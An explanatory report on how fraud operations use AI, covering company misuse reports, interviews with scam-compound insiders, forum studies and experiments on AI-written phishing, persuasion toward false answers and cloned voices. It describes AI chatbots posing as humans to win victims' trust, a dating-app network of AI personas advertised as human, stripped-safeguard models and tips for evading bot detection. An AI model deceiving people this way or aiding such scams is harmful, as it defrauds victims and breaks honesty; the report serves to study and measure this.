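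Language also limited scammers. A fluent writer of English soon earns back his wages because he has hundreds of millions of potential victims, while a fluent writer of Icelandic has fewer than half a million. Machine translation had already reduced this disadvantage before 2022, especially for ads, which a scammer needs to translate only once. It helped less in a fake courtship, where he has to understand jokes and answer questions for weeks without sounding foreign. Speakers of small languages therefore had some protection, even though they were no harder to deceive. Taiwan, with 23 million people, was already large enough to attract so many investment scam ads that it passed a law against them in 2023.

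Before AI, scammers could rarely imitate a particular relative's voice. Stajano and Wilson observe that people are good at recognising those they know, by face, voice or shared memories, but bad at checking who a stranger is. The roles scammers most often played when contacting Gallup's respondents are consistent with this. Few people know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so a confident caller can pass as someone who works there.

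To pose as a friend, scammers had to hide their own voices by texting under a false name, calling on a bad line or using a stolen account. In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and posted that she had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, lost C$40,000, and at least four of her other military colleagues lost money. "I thought I was talking to a trusted friend," Lavery told Reuters. He discovered the fraud when he phoned her. A scammer with a copy of her voice might have been able to keep up the deception on that call, but only if he could also redirect it to his own phone.

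## What do scam operations use AI for?

Scam operations mostly use AI to write and translate messages. The evidence comes from AI companies, which can read what criminals type into their chatbots; from people who have worked in scam operations and described their jobs to researchers; and from open forums where small-time fraudsters discuss their methods. Each source covers only part of the trade.

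### Date Bait, from the first ad to the last payment

OpenAI was able to describe every stage of a dating scam it named Date Bait. According to the company, the scam very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia.

The scammers first used ChatGPT to write ads for an invented dating and escort service called Klub Romantis, then paid social media platforms to show them to men interested in "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". Men who followed the link reached an AI chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked them to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent them to the messaging app Telegram.

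On Telegram, the target chatted with both automated software and human workers using ChatGPT. The "receptionists" became more romantic and more explicit, then invited him to join a fake dating platform. There he saw profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-written announcements congratulating other, invented clients on bonuses and prizes.

Once the target trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the target to complete a series of "tasks". The tasks were increasingly large payments for things such as a VIP card or a hotel deposit.

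In the last stage, which the scammers called the "kill", they invented fees, such as a "verification deposit", to get one more large payment. In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200, though OpenAI's caption gives $12,000, apparently by mistake) to correct a made-up data error. When a victim had paid all he could, they blocked him and marked his case as closed.

The gang also used ChatGPT for office work. The model translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and wrote daily reports that listed each target, the staff working on him and the amount they hoped to take in the "kill".

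The chatbot handled the conversation alone only at the start, when a clumsy answer would at worst drive away a stranger who had clicked on an ad. Human scammers became more involved as the sums grew.

OpenAI thinks Date Bait probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest that they took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. If both estimates are roughly right, a typical victim lost a few hundred dollars, compared with about $212,000 in the Su case. One would expect small losses if AI had made poorer targets worth pursuing. But a scam built on small "tasks" might have aimed at small sums anyway, and nobody knows how much labour the gang would have needed without ChatGPT.

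OpenAI's investigators judged that how a scam reached its targets, whether through mass messages or targeted ads, played a significant role in its success "regardless of the degree to which the operation used AI". They did not think AI explained which scams did well, but admitted that their evidence was too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

The same report has a better comparison, though it comes from political propaganda. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the main difference seems to have been the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This supports the idea that distribution limits reach. Because the comparison measures views rather than payments, it cannot show whether AI-written messages persuade more of the people they reach.

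### What AI companies see

Date Bait was unusually automated. In October 2025, OpenAI described three months of work against scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks like translation. Some groups also asked it to invent detailed biographies for fake investment experts, then pasted in messages from their targets and had it reply in character.

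An OpenAI investigator saw one of these scams from the victim's side. A gang probably based in Cambodia had used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers, including the investigator's. The scammers invited people to join WhatsApp groups with names similar to that of a real investment firm. In the groups, about half a dozen accounts discussed investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with different amounts of experience and confidence. The scammers had generated the entire conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

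A gang in Nigeria asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with social media ads, and had it check the gang's drafts against the platform's published rules. Other scammers told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which might have revealed that AI wrote the text.

The scammers in an operation that OpenAI called False Witness also used ChatGPT most often for translation. They targeted people who had already lost money to a scam, posing as lawyers from at least six invented firms and offering to recover the losses for a fee. ChatGPT translated messages to and from their targets, and the scammers sometimes asked it for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make fake membership cards for the New York State Bar Association. Before AI, forging such a card took some skill with image software.

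The Cambodian network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026 used AI for a similar mix of tasks. It made images of passports, legal notices and confirmations of share purchases, and kept records of its workers' debts and fines. According to OpenAI, some members created job ads for "chatters" in the border town of Poipet, promising flights, meals, accommodation and visas. So a gang with access to ChatGPT was still recruiting people to talk to victims. Either AI was not yet doing enough of the talking to replace them, or the gang was growing faster than AI could save it labour.

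OpenAI can see only its own users, so these reports omit gangs that run freely downloadable models on their own computers. They also omit gangs that use ChatGPT too little to be noticed. The estimates of harm are also weak because they rest mostly on what the scammers wrote to each other or to ChatGPT.

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. This doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes, because a person who asks about a suspicious text may protect only himself, while a scammer may send the same AI-written text to thousands of people.

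Other companies' reports have different biases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents the most notable and novel cases of criminals using the company's Claude models, and warns that they are not typical. Google's reports deal largely with hackers. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "productivity gains" in researching targets, social engineering and writing malicious software. Many of the users were government-backed groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in May, described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Both editions fit the idea that AI speeds up existing work, but scammers trying to take a victim's savings have different needs from spies looking for passwords.

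### What scam workers do with ChatGPT

Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 insiders cover a worker's whole day, which no single AI company can see. Most of the insiders came from scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, some of them trafficked, run scams. The researchers found them through charities, survivors' networks and their own contacts. For safety, the researchers took notes instead of recording the conversations.

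The researchers also asked about AI in interviews from late 2024 into 2025, and all 34 people they interviewed reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty of them described reaching it through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared government surveillance.

Workers usually copied text into ChatGPT and pasted the answer into the chat with the victim. They mainly used it to polish rough drafts (for instance, to sound like an "upper-class professional"), translate messages, and write replies. Translation let them target speakers of Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. To get a reply, they pasted in the victim's latest messages or the entire conversation.

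At least three quarters of the 34 also reported synthetic faces or voices, for example in short video calls to "prove" that a persona was real. Fewer than 35% described attempts to automate more of the work. In some of these attempts, ChatGPT varied the wording of "wrong number" texts. In others, one worker used it to answer several victims at once.

Answering several victims at once is the clearest way to save labour, but it was still experimental. The routine uses are harder to classify as "cheaper" or "more effective". If a gang would otherwise have hired a Spanish speaker, ChatGPT makes the scam cheaper. If it would have relied on a worker's bad Spanish, the scam becomes more convincing, and if it would not have targeted Spain at all, it gains new victims. One syndicate's AI specialist said of language models, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing."

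The figure of 87%, the share of staff who worked on contact and trust in the Myanmar operation, needs some care. It comes from a single division, although the paper's summary applies it to scam labour in general. It also counts people whose work AI might take over, not people whom AI has replaced. Gressel and colleagues had heard of gangs automating the first contact, but of none that had handed the whole of the trust-building stage to AI. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because coerced workers were still cheaper. (Whether a chatbot would win as much trust as those workers is a separate question, which the researchers tested in a week-long experiment.)

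Insiders agreed that senior staff handled the final stage. Once a victim trusted a worker, the worker had to pass the conversation to a specialist, who introduced the fake investment and dealt with doubts. This stage is short, so automating it would save little labour, and a mistake can waste weeks of courtship and lose a lot of money. Gressel and colleagues therefore expect people to keep doing it even after AI takes over the earlier conversations.

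Trafficking survivors can describe their own work, but they may know little about what the syndicate's programmers were testing in another building. The researchers partly made up for this by also interviewing 30 people in more senior roles, including AI specialists and money launderers. But the interviews ended in 2025, and language models have become much more capable since.

### What small-time fraudsters tell each other

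Hughes and colleagues studied people in the scam business who work alone or in small groups and swap advice on open forums. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for words connected with AI and kept 97,895 discussions that began between the release of ChatGPT and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. They later added a smaller sample that runs to July 2026.

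The forum users closest to romance scammers sell sexual conversations, pictures and videos while posing as someone else. Some used AI to keep up with more customers at once, while others used it to give a few customers more convincing attention or to get fake accounts past identity checks. In early 2025 one user described answering messages in a cloned voice and, in a few cases, holding a live video call with a false face. Another warned that customers could expose a chatbot by asking it a complicated question.

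Automation was common in this trade long before language models, and AI seems to have made the trade more crowded. As potential victims grew warier of machines, some users began to treat being human as a selling point. When one mentioned working with a real woman who was good at talking to customers, another advised advertising that she was real and charging more. If that advice is sound, the ease of automating conversation has made it less valuable to customers who suspect they are talking to a machine.

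Much the same happened to people who fill websites with cheap articles for advertising income. From 2024 they complained that their income was falling, partly because Google had started to answer searches with AI summaries. Many responded by using language models to produce even more articles, each of which cost less to write but also earned less. Hughes and colleagues expect this kind of saturation to limit criminal businesses.

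AI has made more difference to bots, the automated accounts that scammers and spammers use to build an audience. Platforms catch bots partly by looking for repeated patterns, and a language model can make every post different. Forum users also advised each other to disguise bots by increasing an account's activity gradually, adding random delays and connecting through mobile networks. In 2026 they talked much more about phone farms, collections of real handsets that get around platforms' checks on devices.

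Large gangs don't need to discuss their methods on open forums, and even a lone scammer with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming this business, someone would be selling tools and tutorials for it, and they found very few for sale.

That reply is weaker for scams than for hacking. If an ordinary chatbot is the best tool, nobody needs to buy a special one from a criminal. When users asked for AI-driven bots, the researchers saw others recommend a commercial company's product. They also noticed that discussion of automated articles peaked early and then declined, which they thought might mean the methods had started to work. A lack of discussion can therefore reflect either success or failure. But users shared a burst of tips about automated articles before the decline, and the researchers found nothing similar for commercial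 fraud with fake voices or video.

### Can AI turn a beginner into a fraudster?

AI could also increase fraud by bringing in people who lacked the skill for it. Swartz and colleagues count romance-baiting among the scams that AI makes easier to enter. There is little evidence of this on the forums. For a while, sellers advertised chatbots built for crime, but users mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. People who said they had developed one much-publicised product eventually admitted that it was ChatGPT without the restrictions.

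AI coding tools became normal on the forums in 2026. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of them, and other users finished a program but found no way to make money from it. But this is mainly evidence about writing software, and a scammer has little need to write any when he can buy a copy of a trading platform for about $200.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a more direct test of how much help a criminal could get by questioning a chatbot. The researchers divided each of three crimes into six stages, from planning to expansion, and wrote two questions for each stage. The crimes were romance scams, identity theft, and posing as a chief executive to get an employee to transfer money. The user admitted to a criminal purpose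 in one version and gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security, in the other.

The researchers put these questions to 14 models and had another model grade the answers on two scales from 1 to 6. One scale measured how directly a criminal could use the answer. Here 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, which means that the model refused or gave only generic information. Just 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which the material was ready to use. The share was 22.5% for two models that had been through extra training to remove their safeguards. The other scale measured whether the answer went beyond what a basic web search would find, and 67.5% of answers did not. (Experts estimated what a search would find; nobody ran the searches for comparison.)

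Mai and colleagues conclude that the information text models provide gives fraudsters fairly little extra help. That seems right for the models they tested, which all date from 2025 or earlier. But scam workers mostly want a chatbot to do work for them rather than give them information. A worker who asks for a friendly message in good Spanish gets the text he needs without learning anything about crime, and the model has no reason to refuse. A test made up of questions about how to commit fraud will largely miss this kind of help.

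The researchers also wrote separate versions of the questions for a criminal with few technical skills, a skilled one and an organised group. The models gave all three nearly the same amount of help. No beginners took part, so this does not show that beginners gain as much from AI as experts do. To test that, researchers would have to ask inexperienced people to plan a scam, some with a chatbot and some with only a search engine, and compare the results.

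Scam compounds were already turning inexperienced people into fraudsters without AI. They gave new workers detailed playbooks, ready-made personas and training in how to provide "emotional value". One Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues that the team had scripted dialogues and "just had to copy and paste". But the scripts could not give workers fluency in another language or good answers to unexpected questions. ChatGPT can provide both, so a gang can now recruit from a wider pool of workers and target victims in more countries.

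A beginner working alone gets the same help with language from AI but lacks nearly everything else a scam compound provides, including a stock of social media accounts, an advertising budget and a launderer. On one forum, a user guessed that if 5,000 people there copied a successful AI-generated "influencer", 4,995 would fail, because the company behind the original had money for advertising and fake followers. The figure is made up, but the reasoning is sound. AI probably does more to expand existing gangs than to create new ones.

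### Has AI run a scam from start to finish?

The appendix to *Attention Paper* (2023) predicted that a person would only have to set the goal of a romance scam. Language models would then find suitable victims, study them, register accounts and hold the conversations.

The closest real case is a network of more than 20 dating apps that Anthropic disrupted in 2026. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build the apps and to pose as people on them, but advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

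A worker in a scam compound may handle dozens of conversations at once. If most of those 25,000 people were active at the same time, the studio would have needed hundreds of workers to do what Claude did. This is good evidence that AI can take over the conversations on a large scale, but it doesn't show that AI gets more money out of people, because the 25,000 figure is for people who chatted with a persona, whether or not they paid.

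A dating app may also be easier to automate than romance-baiting. Dating apps usually earn money from subscriptions and small purchases. If these apps did too, the studio didn't need someone skilled at persuading victims to hand over their savings.

The studio also recruited real people and mixed them in with the bots, mainly so that they could appear on live video calls and follow users on social media when someone wanted proof that a match was real. Another AI model wrote some of the recruits' messages.

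## Does AI win victims' trust better than a human scammer?

AI makes fraud more effective, not just cheaper, only if victims trust it more, or pay it more, than they would a person running the same scam. In an experiment modelled on romance-baiting, participants trusted the AI more than the human operators, but those operators were beginners with six hours' training. AI has also beaten paid amateurs at arguing for false answers in a quiz. Skilled human phishers have done as well as AI or better, though only against models that are now old or were small for their time. None of these experiments measured money lost to a scam, because researchers cannot defraud their volunteers.

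### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The volunteers did not know that one of them was an AI. Both partners followed a seven-day plan for building trust, which the researchers based on scammers' playbooks and real victims' chats. The conversations stayed platonic.

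On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scammer's fake trading platform. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked. In a survey afterwards, they also reported more trust in the AI. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap this large in overall trust would turn up by chance in about 7 of every 1,000 such experiments (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and less certain on reliability, such as expecting the partner to keep a promise (p = 0.076).

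Volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. One described it as "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time, volunteers accepted the excuse that it was being forgetful. Some briefly wondered whether it was an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all decided it was human.

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. They attributed this to hindsight. The volunteers could also compare the AI with a real person, which a victim talking to a single stranger cannot do.

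### Ten people against four

About ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the app when the AI asked, and about four (18%) did when the human asked. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value for it. Because every participant dealt with both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. On an exact test, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The trust scores are therefore better evidence than the app installations.

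The partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. The AI had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve that app. Some volunteers may have had more use for a productivity app, or wanted to do a new friend a favour. Swapping the apps for half of the group would have ruled out the first explanation.

Both partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, which gave volunteers a reason to go along with them. This probably made both rates higher than a stranger on the internet would get, but it does not explain why the AI did better.

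Ten of the 32 people who started the experiment dropped out. According to the researchers, the dropouts lacked time or interest, and none left because of distress. A scammer fails when the target loses interest, so counting only the people who stayed leaves out some of the failures. The required 15 minutes a day causes a similar problem because it kept volunteers talking through the early stage when many real targets stop replying.

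The biggest doubt concerns the human partners, who came from the lead researcher's university and chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, in the compounds, a desperate need to succeed, so they would probably have done better. Wired's headline, that AI scammers are better at building trust than humans, therefore goes too far, because the study showed only that an AI won more trust than beginners did over one week.

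Even so, a real scam worker who handles dozens of conversations at once cannot give each victim much attention, a disadvantage these beginners did not have. Attention may explain much of the result, because the AI could answer within minutes all day long and ask about everything the volunteer mentioned. A gang could get the same attention from human workers by giving each of them fewer victims, but it would have to pay for more workers. If this explanation is right, AI wins more trust because it makes attention cheap, so lower labour costs lead to a higher conversion rate.

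### Matching an expert and beating one

Phishing trials can involve far more people, and most record what people do rather than how they feel. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports a trial in which human experts clearly beat GPT-4. A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reported that AI and human experts had the same success rate, 54%. When a person checked and corrected the AI's emails, the rate rose only to 56%.

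AI and experts tied, but the trial was too small to prove that they are equally good. Each group had about 25 people, so a single click moved the rate by four percentage points, and the true gap could be nearly 30 points in either direction. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) republished the same click rates in a journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, so the later date does not mean that they tested newer models.

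Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its compulsory security training. Some employees received a generic email written by either a person or AI, and others received one that an AI system had tailored to them using information from the web. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing tailored emails to another 100 employees, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write. This is a fairer comparison than the earlier trial, in which the experts wrote one email for their whole group.

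| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate | Click rate among staff with information online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | about 5% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | about 7% |
| Tailored, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Tailored, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.2% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the AI's tailored emails, because for that group they divide by the number sent rather than the number delivered.)

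The human expert won easily, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. But the AI system used models small enough to run on a single graphics card. The researchers chose them partly to protect employees' privacy and partly because they assumed that criminals would avoid commercial chatbots for secrecy, though scam workers routinely use ChatGPT. In a small side test, ChatGPT also produced better profiles of targets than the small models did. An expert can therefore beat a weak AI, but the leading models of 2026 are far more capable, and none of these trials tested one against a skilled human phisher.

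The AI's advantage over bulk phishing came from tailoring emails to their recipients. When the AI and a person both wrote generic emails, the AI's did no better overall. Among employees with information about them online, the tailored emails drew about one and a half times as many clicks as the generic AI email and about twice as many as the generic human one. Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison overstates the effect. The AI could tailor emails only to employees with information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any, who clicked less.

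The AI's tailored emails did worse against the employees with the most information online, who clicked on 6.3% of them, while the rest clicked on more than 12%. The researchers found that the AI stuck less closely to the facts about a person when it had more material to draw on.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers to rate AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. With each extra level, the odds that workers said they would click rose by 28%, but wrong or out-of-place details made them suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake, so they may respond differently to emails in their own inboxes.

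The expert got a higher click rate but spent nearly half an hour of work per click. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. If all clicks are worth the same, the AI is better value whenever the expert's time is worth more than about 60 cents an hour.

Most scammers are not experts, so an AI that only equals a good phisher could still write more convincing messages than they do. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than samples of real phishing.

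AI's contribution is less clear when it targets older people. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. Nobody received a human-written email, so the trial cannot show whether AI did better than a person would have. The low rate also doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool than the students and university affiliates who clicked 54% of the time. The emails to the students and affiliates drew on research into each recipient, while the older volunteers got templates with offers such as free coffee. They had also agreed to take part in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful.

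### Arguing for a false answer

A scammer has to persuade people of untrue things, and AI can do this well. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to influence them by text chat. For 354 quiz takers, the partner was another participant, who earned money by succeeding, and for another 354 it was the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A further 180 people took the quiz alone. On each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

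Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human partner did. These figures understate the difference because people also make mistakes on their own. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. Accuracy was 62% with a misleading human partner and 55% with a misleading Claude, so Claude lowered it by about twice as much.

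Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice less often (61% of the time, down from 73%), whereas catching out a human partner made almost no difference to how often they followed that partner's advice.

If scam victims react the same way, an AI that tells one obvious lie could lose them. But a quiz offers ten chances to catch a lie in one sitting, while a romance-baiter can go for weeks without saying anything the victim can check. The fake trading platform then supplies "evidence" that the investment works.

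The humans in this experiment were ordinary members of an online research panel. They typed about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. The researchers link part of Claude's success to its use of words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally". A practised scammer can also sound certain and can paste in a long, polished script, so Claude's advantage over one would probably be smaller.

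The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, though it did better when it argued for wrong answers (35% against 28%). This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment.

Other experiments tested whether AI persuades less well when it has to lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of their four experiments, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about as well. When the researchers told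 it to use only true information, it raised belief by 4.6 points, which suggests that much of the effect came from invented evidence.

After a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Scammers try to prevent such conversations. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they moved victims to private messaging apps, partly to isolate them.

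The conspiracy experiments did not test a person telling the same lies, so they cannot show that AI lies better than people do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to fraud in its use of money, has the same limitation. It covered 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed finance, health or public policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and then chose whether to commit money. The AI changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the effects varied between topics and countries. The comparison group read information cards, and a persuasive conversation may work better than cards whether the speaker is an AI or a person.

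According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), some studies that compare AI with people directly find that AI does as well or better, others find that it does worse, and differences in context explain much of the variation. The size of Claude's lead in a quiz therefore can't be assumed to hold for fraud. Its ability to argue fluently and confidently for something false probably does carry over, since scam victims also deal with a stranger through a screen. But a scam victim may be deciding whether to send that stranger his savings, which is a much bigger risk than losing a small quiz bonus.

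### From a click to a loss

People may click a link in an email because they believe the email or because they are curious, and in the German trial the link led only to a page about security training. Installing an app takes more trust than clicking, but Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that it involves much lower stakes than an investment, so their 46% does not predict how many people would lose money.

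The researchers who found the tie at 54% assumed that 2.35% of people who click go on to pay. At that rate, about 13 of every 1,000 people who received the AI's emails would pay, compared with about 3 of every 1,000 who received the adapted spam. This fourfold difference depends on everyone who clicks being equally likely to pay.

Herley's argument about the Nigerian email suggests that a believable story also attracts people who back out later. AI could therefore quadruple the number of clicks but increase losses by much less. Losses could also grow more than clicks if a message that mentions the victim's own work or colleagues keeps him convinced for longer.

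In romance-baiting, scammers first win a victim's trust, and then senior staff ask for money. If AI doubled the number of victims who reached that second stage, losses would double only if the senior staff could handle all of them and still persuaded the same share to pay the same amounts.

A victim who tries to pay a scammer may still lose nothing. One of the older volunteers who clicked on an AI-written email, a retired doctor aged 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently nearly lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

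## Do cloned voices and faked video make new frauds possible?

Cloned voices and faked video make new frauds possible in only a few cases. Most frauds that use them are older impersonation scams made more convincing, and a scammer with enough money and staff could have carried them out without AI. The clearest exception is a faked live video call in which the victim sees and hears several people he knows. This has fooled a man who already suspected fraud.

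### A daughter's voice

In May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter sobbing that she was scared. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. He promised to release the daughter at a grocery store. When she wasn't there, Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work the whole time (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*).

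Fake kidnappings are older than voice cloning. Callers used to have an accomplice scream in the background and rely on the parent to panic. Once the sobbing stopped, Del Mastro's caller used the same methods. He told her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her out of the house, which kept her from making the phone call that would have exposed him.

So this fraud is not strictly new. A cloned voice may still make it succeed more often, because some parents who would doubt a stranger's scream will believe one that sounds like their own child. This is hard to confirm from single cases. Police are still investigating this one, and the public evidence for a clone is that a terrified mother recognised the voice.

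Scammers can get the tools easily. In 2025 the magazine Consumer Reports tested six popular cloning products, and four let its researchers copy a voice from publicly available audio once they ticked a box saying they had the right to. Reported losses are still small. People who mentioned AI in complaints to the FBI about such "distress" calls claimed a little over $5 million in losses for 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. That would be roughly a thousand losses the size of Del Mastro's, but the total excludes victims who never complained or never suspected AI.

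### Can people hear the difference?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a similar test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. The listeners could name these figures only about a fifth of the time.

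| Recordings in the pair | Judged the same person, 2025 test | Judged the same person, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar people | 11% | 26% |

(The 2025 figures describe the median listener, and the 2026 figures are averages over all answers.)

The bottom row roughly represents an impostor who doesn't use AI but happens to sound a bit like the person he claims to be. In both tests, a clone closed nearly four fifths of the gap between that impostor and the real speaker. This is a big advantage, but it is a bit smaller than it looks because the people in the bottom row weren't trying to imitate anyone.

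The 2026 test also suggests that an unfamiliar voice was never much of a check. Listeners rejected the real person 31% of the time.

People are only moderately good at telling real voices from fake ones when they know that some are fake. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners to label single clips as real or AI-generated. They labeled 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 studies of this kind and found that accuracy was usually between 60% and 80%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who heard the openings of scam calls did worse than guessing, but the study had only 22 participants and used synthetic voices that didn't imitate anyone in particular.

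A mother knows her daughter's voice far better than these listeners knew the speakers. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people who heard a digital character speak in the cloned voice of someone they knew often noticed the likeness, but also pointed out where it differed from the original. Familiarity doesn't always help, however. In one study that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, 102 people heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. (They could also answer "no idea", so this isn't directly comparable with guessing between two options.)

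Nobody can ethically test how well parents spot a cloned voice when they think their child is in danger. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to cloned newsreaders, and the task did not generally make them worse at spotting the clones. But a memory task is far less distressing than hearing a man shout that a cartel has your daughter. Parents can also attribute a clone's slightly wrong sound to sobbing.

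### The boss and his lawyer

Scammers have long emailed accounts departments, posing as the chief executive, to ask for an urgent, secret payment. This is a form of business email compromise, in which a scammer uses a false or hijacked business identity to get a company to pay the wrong account. A careful employee could defeat the scam by insisting on talking to the boss, but a scammer with a cloned voice or face can agree to the call and impersonate the boss on it.

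The best evidence that cloned voices and faked video matter is a 2024 case in Hong Kong, where a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup paid fraudsters HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). He suspected phishing at first, but put his doubts aside after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) describes a fraud in February 2026 that cost the bank millions. It began when the chairman of Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller then confirmed the request in what two unnamed sources described as an AI copy of a senior lawyer's voice.

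The chairman had his finance department send €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and about €53 million came back, but the sources said some €36 million was still missing. (Their figures leave about €6 million unexplained.)

It is not publicly known whether the chairman would have recognized the lawyer's voice. If not, the clone may not have been necessary, because any caller who sounded like a senior Italian lawyer might have done just as well.

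A US case raises the same doubt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, announced charges against three men arrested in Spain and Britain. They have not yet been extradited, so no court has tested the allegations. Prosecutors say the group stole about $129 million. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an employee would first get an email from a fake chief executive about a confidential deal. The scammers would then call by phone or video, using AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The fake executive would send the employee to an outside lawyer, who explained where to wire the money.

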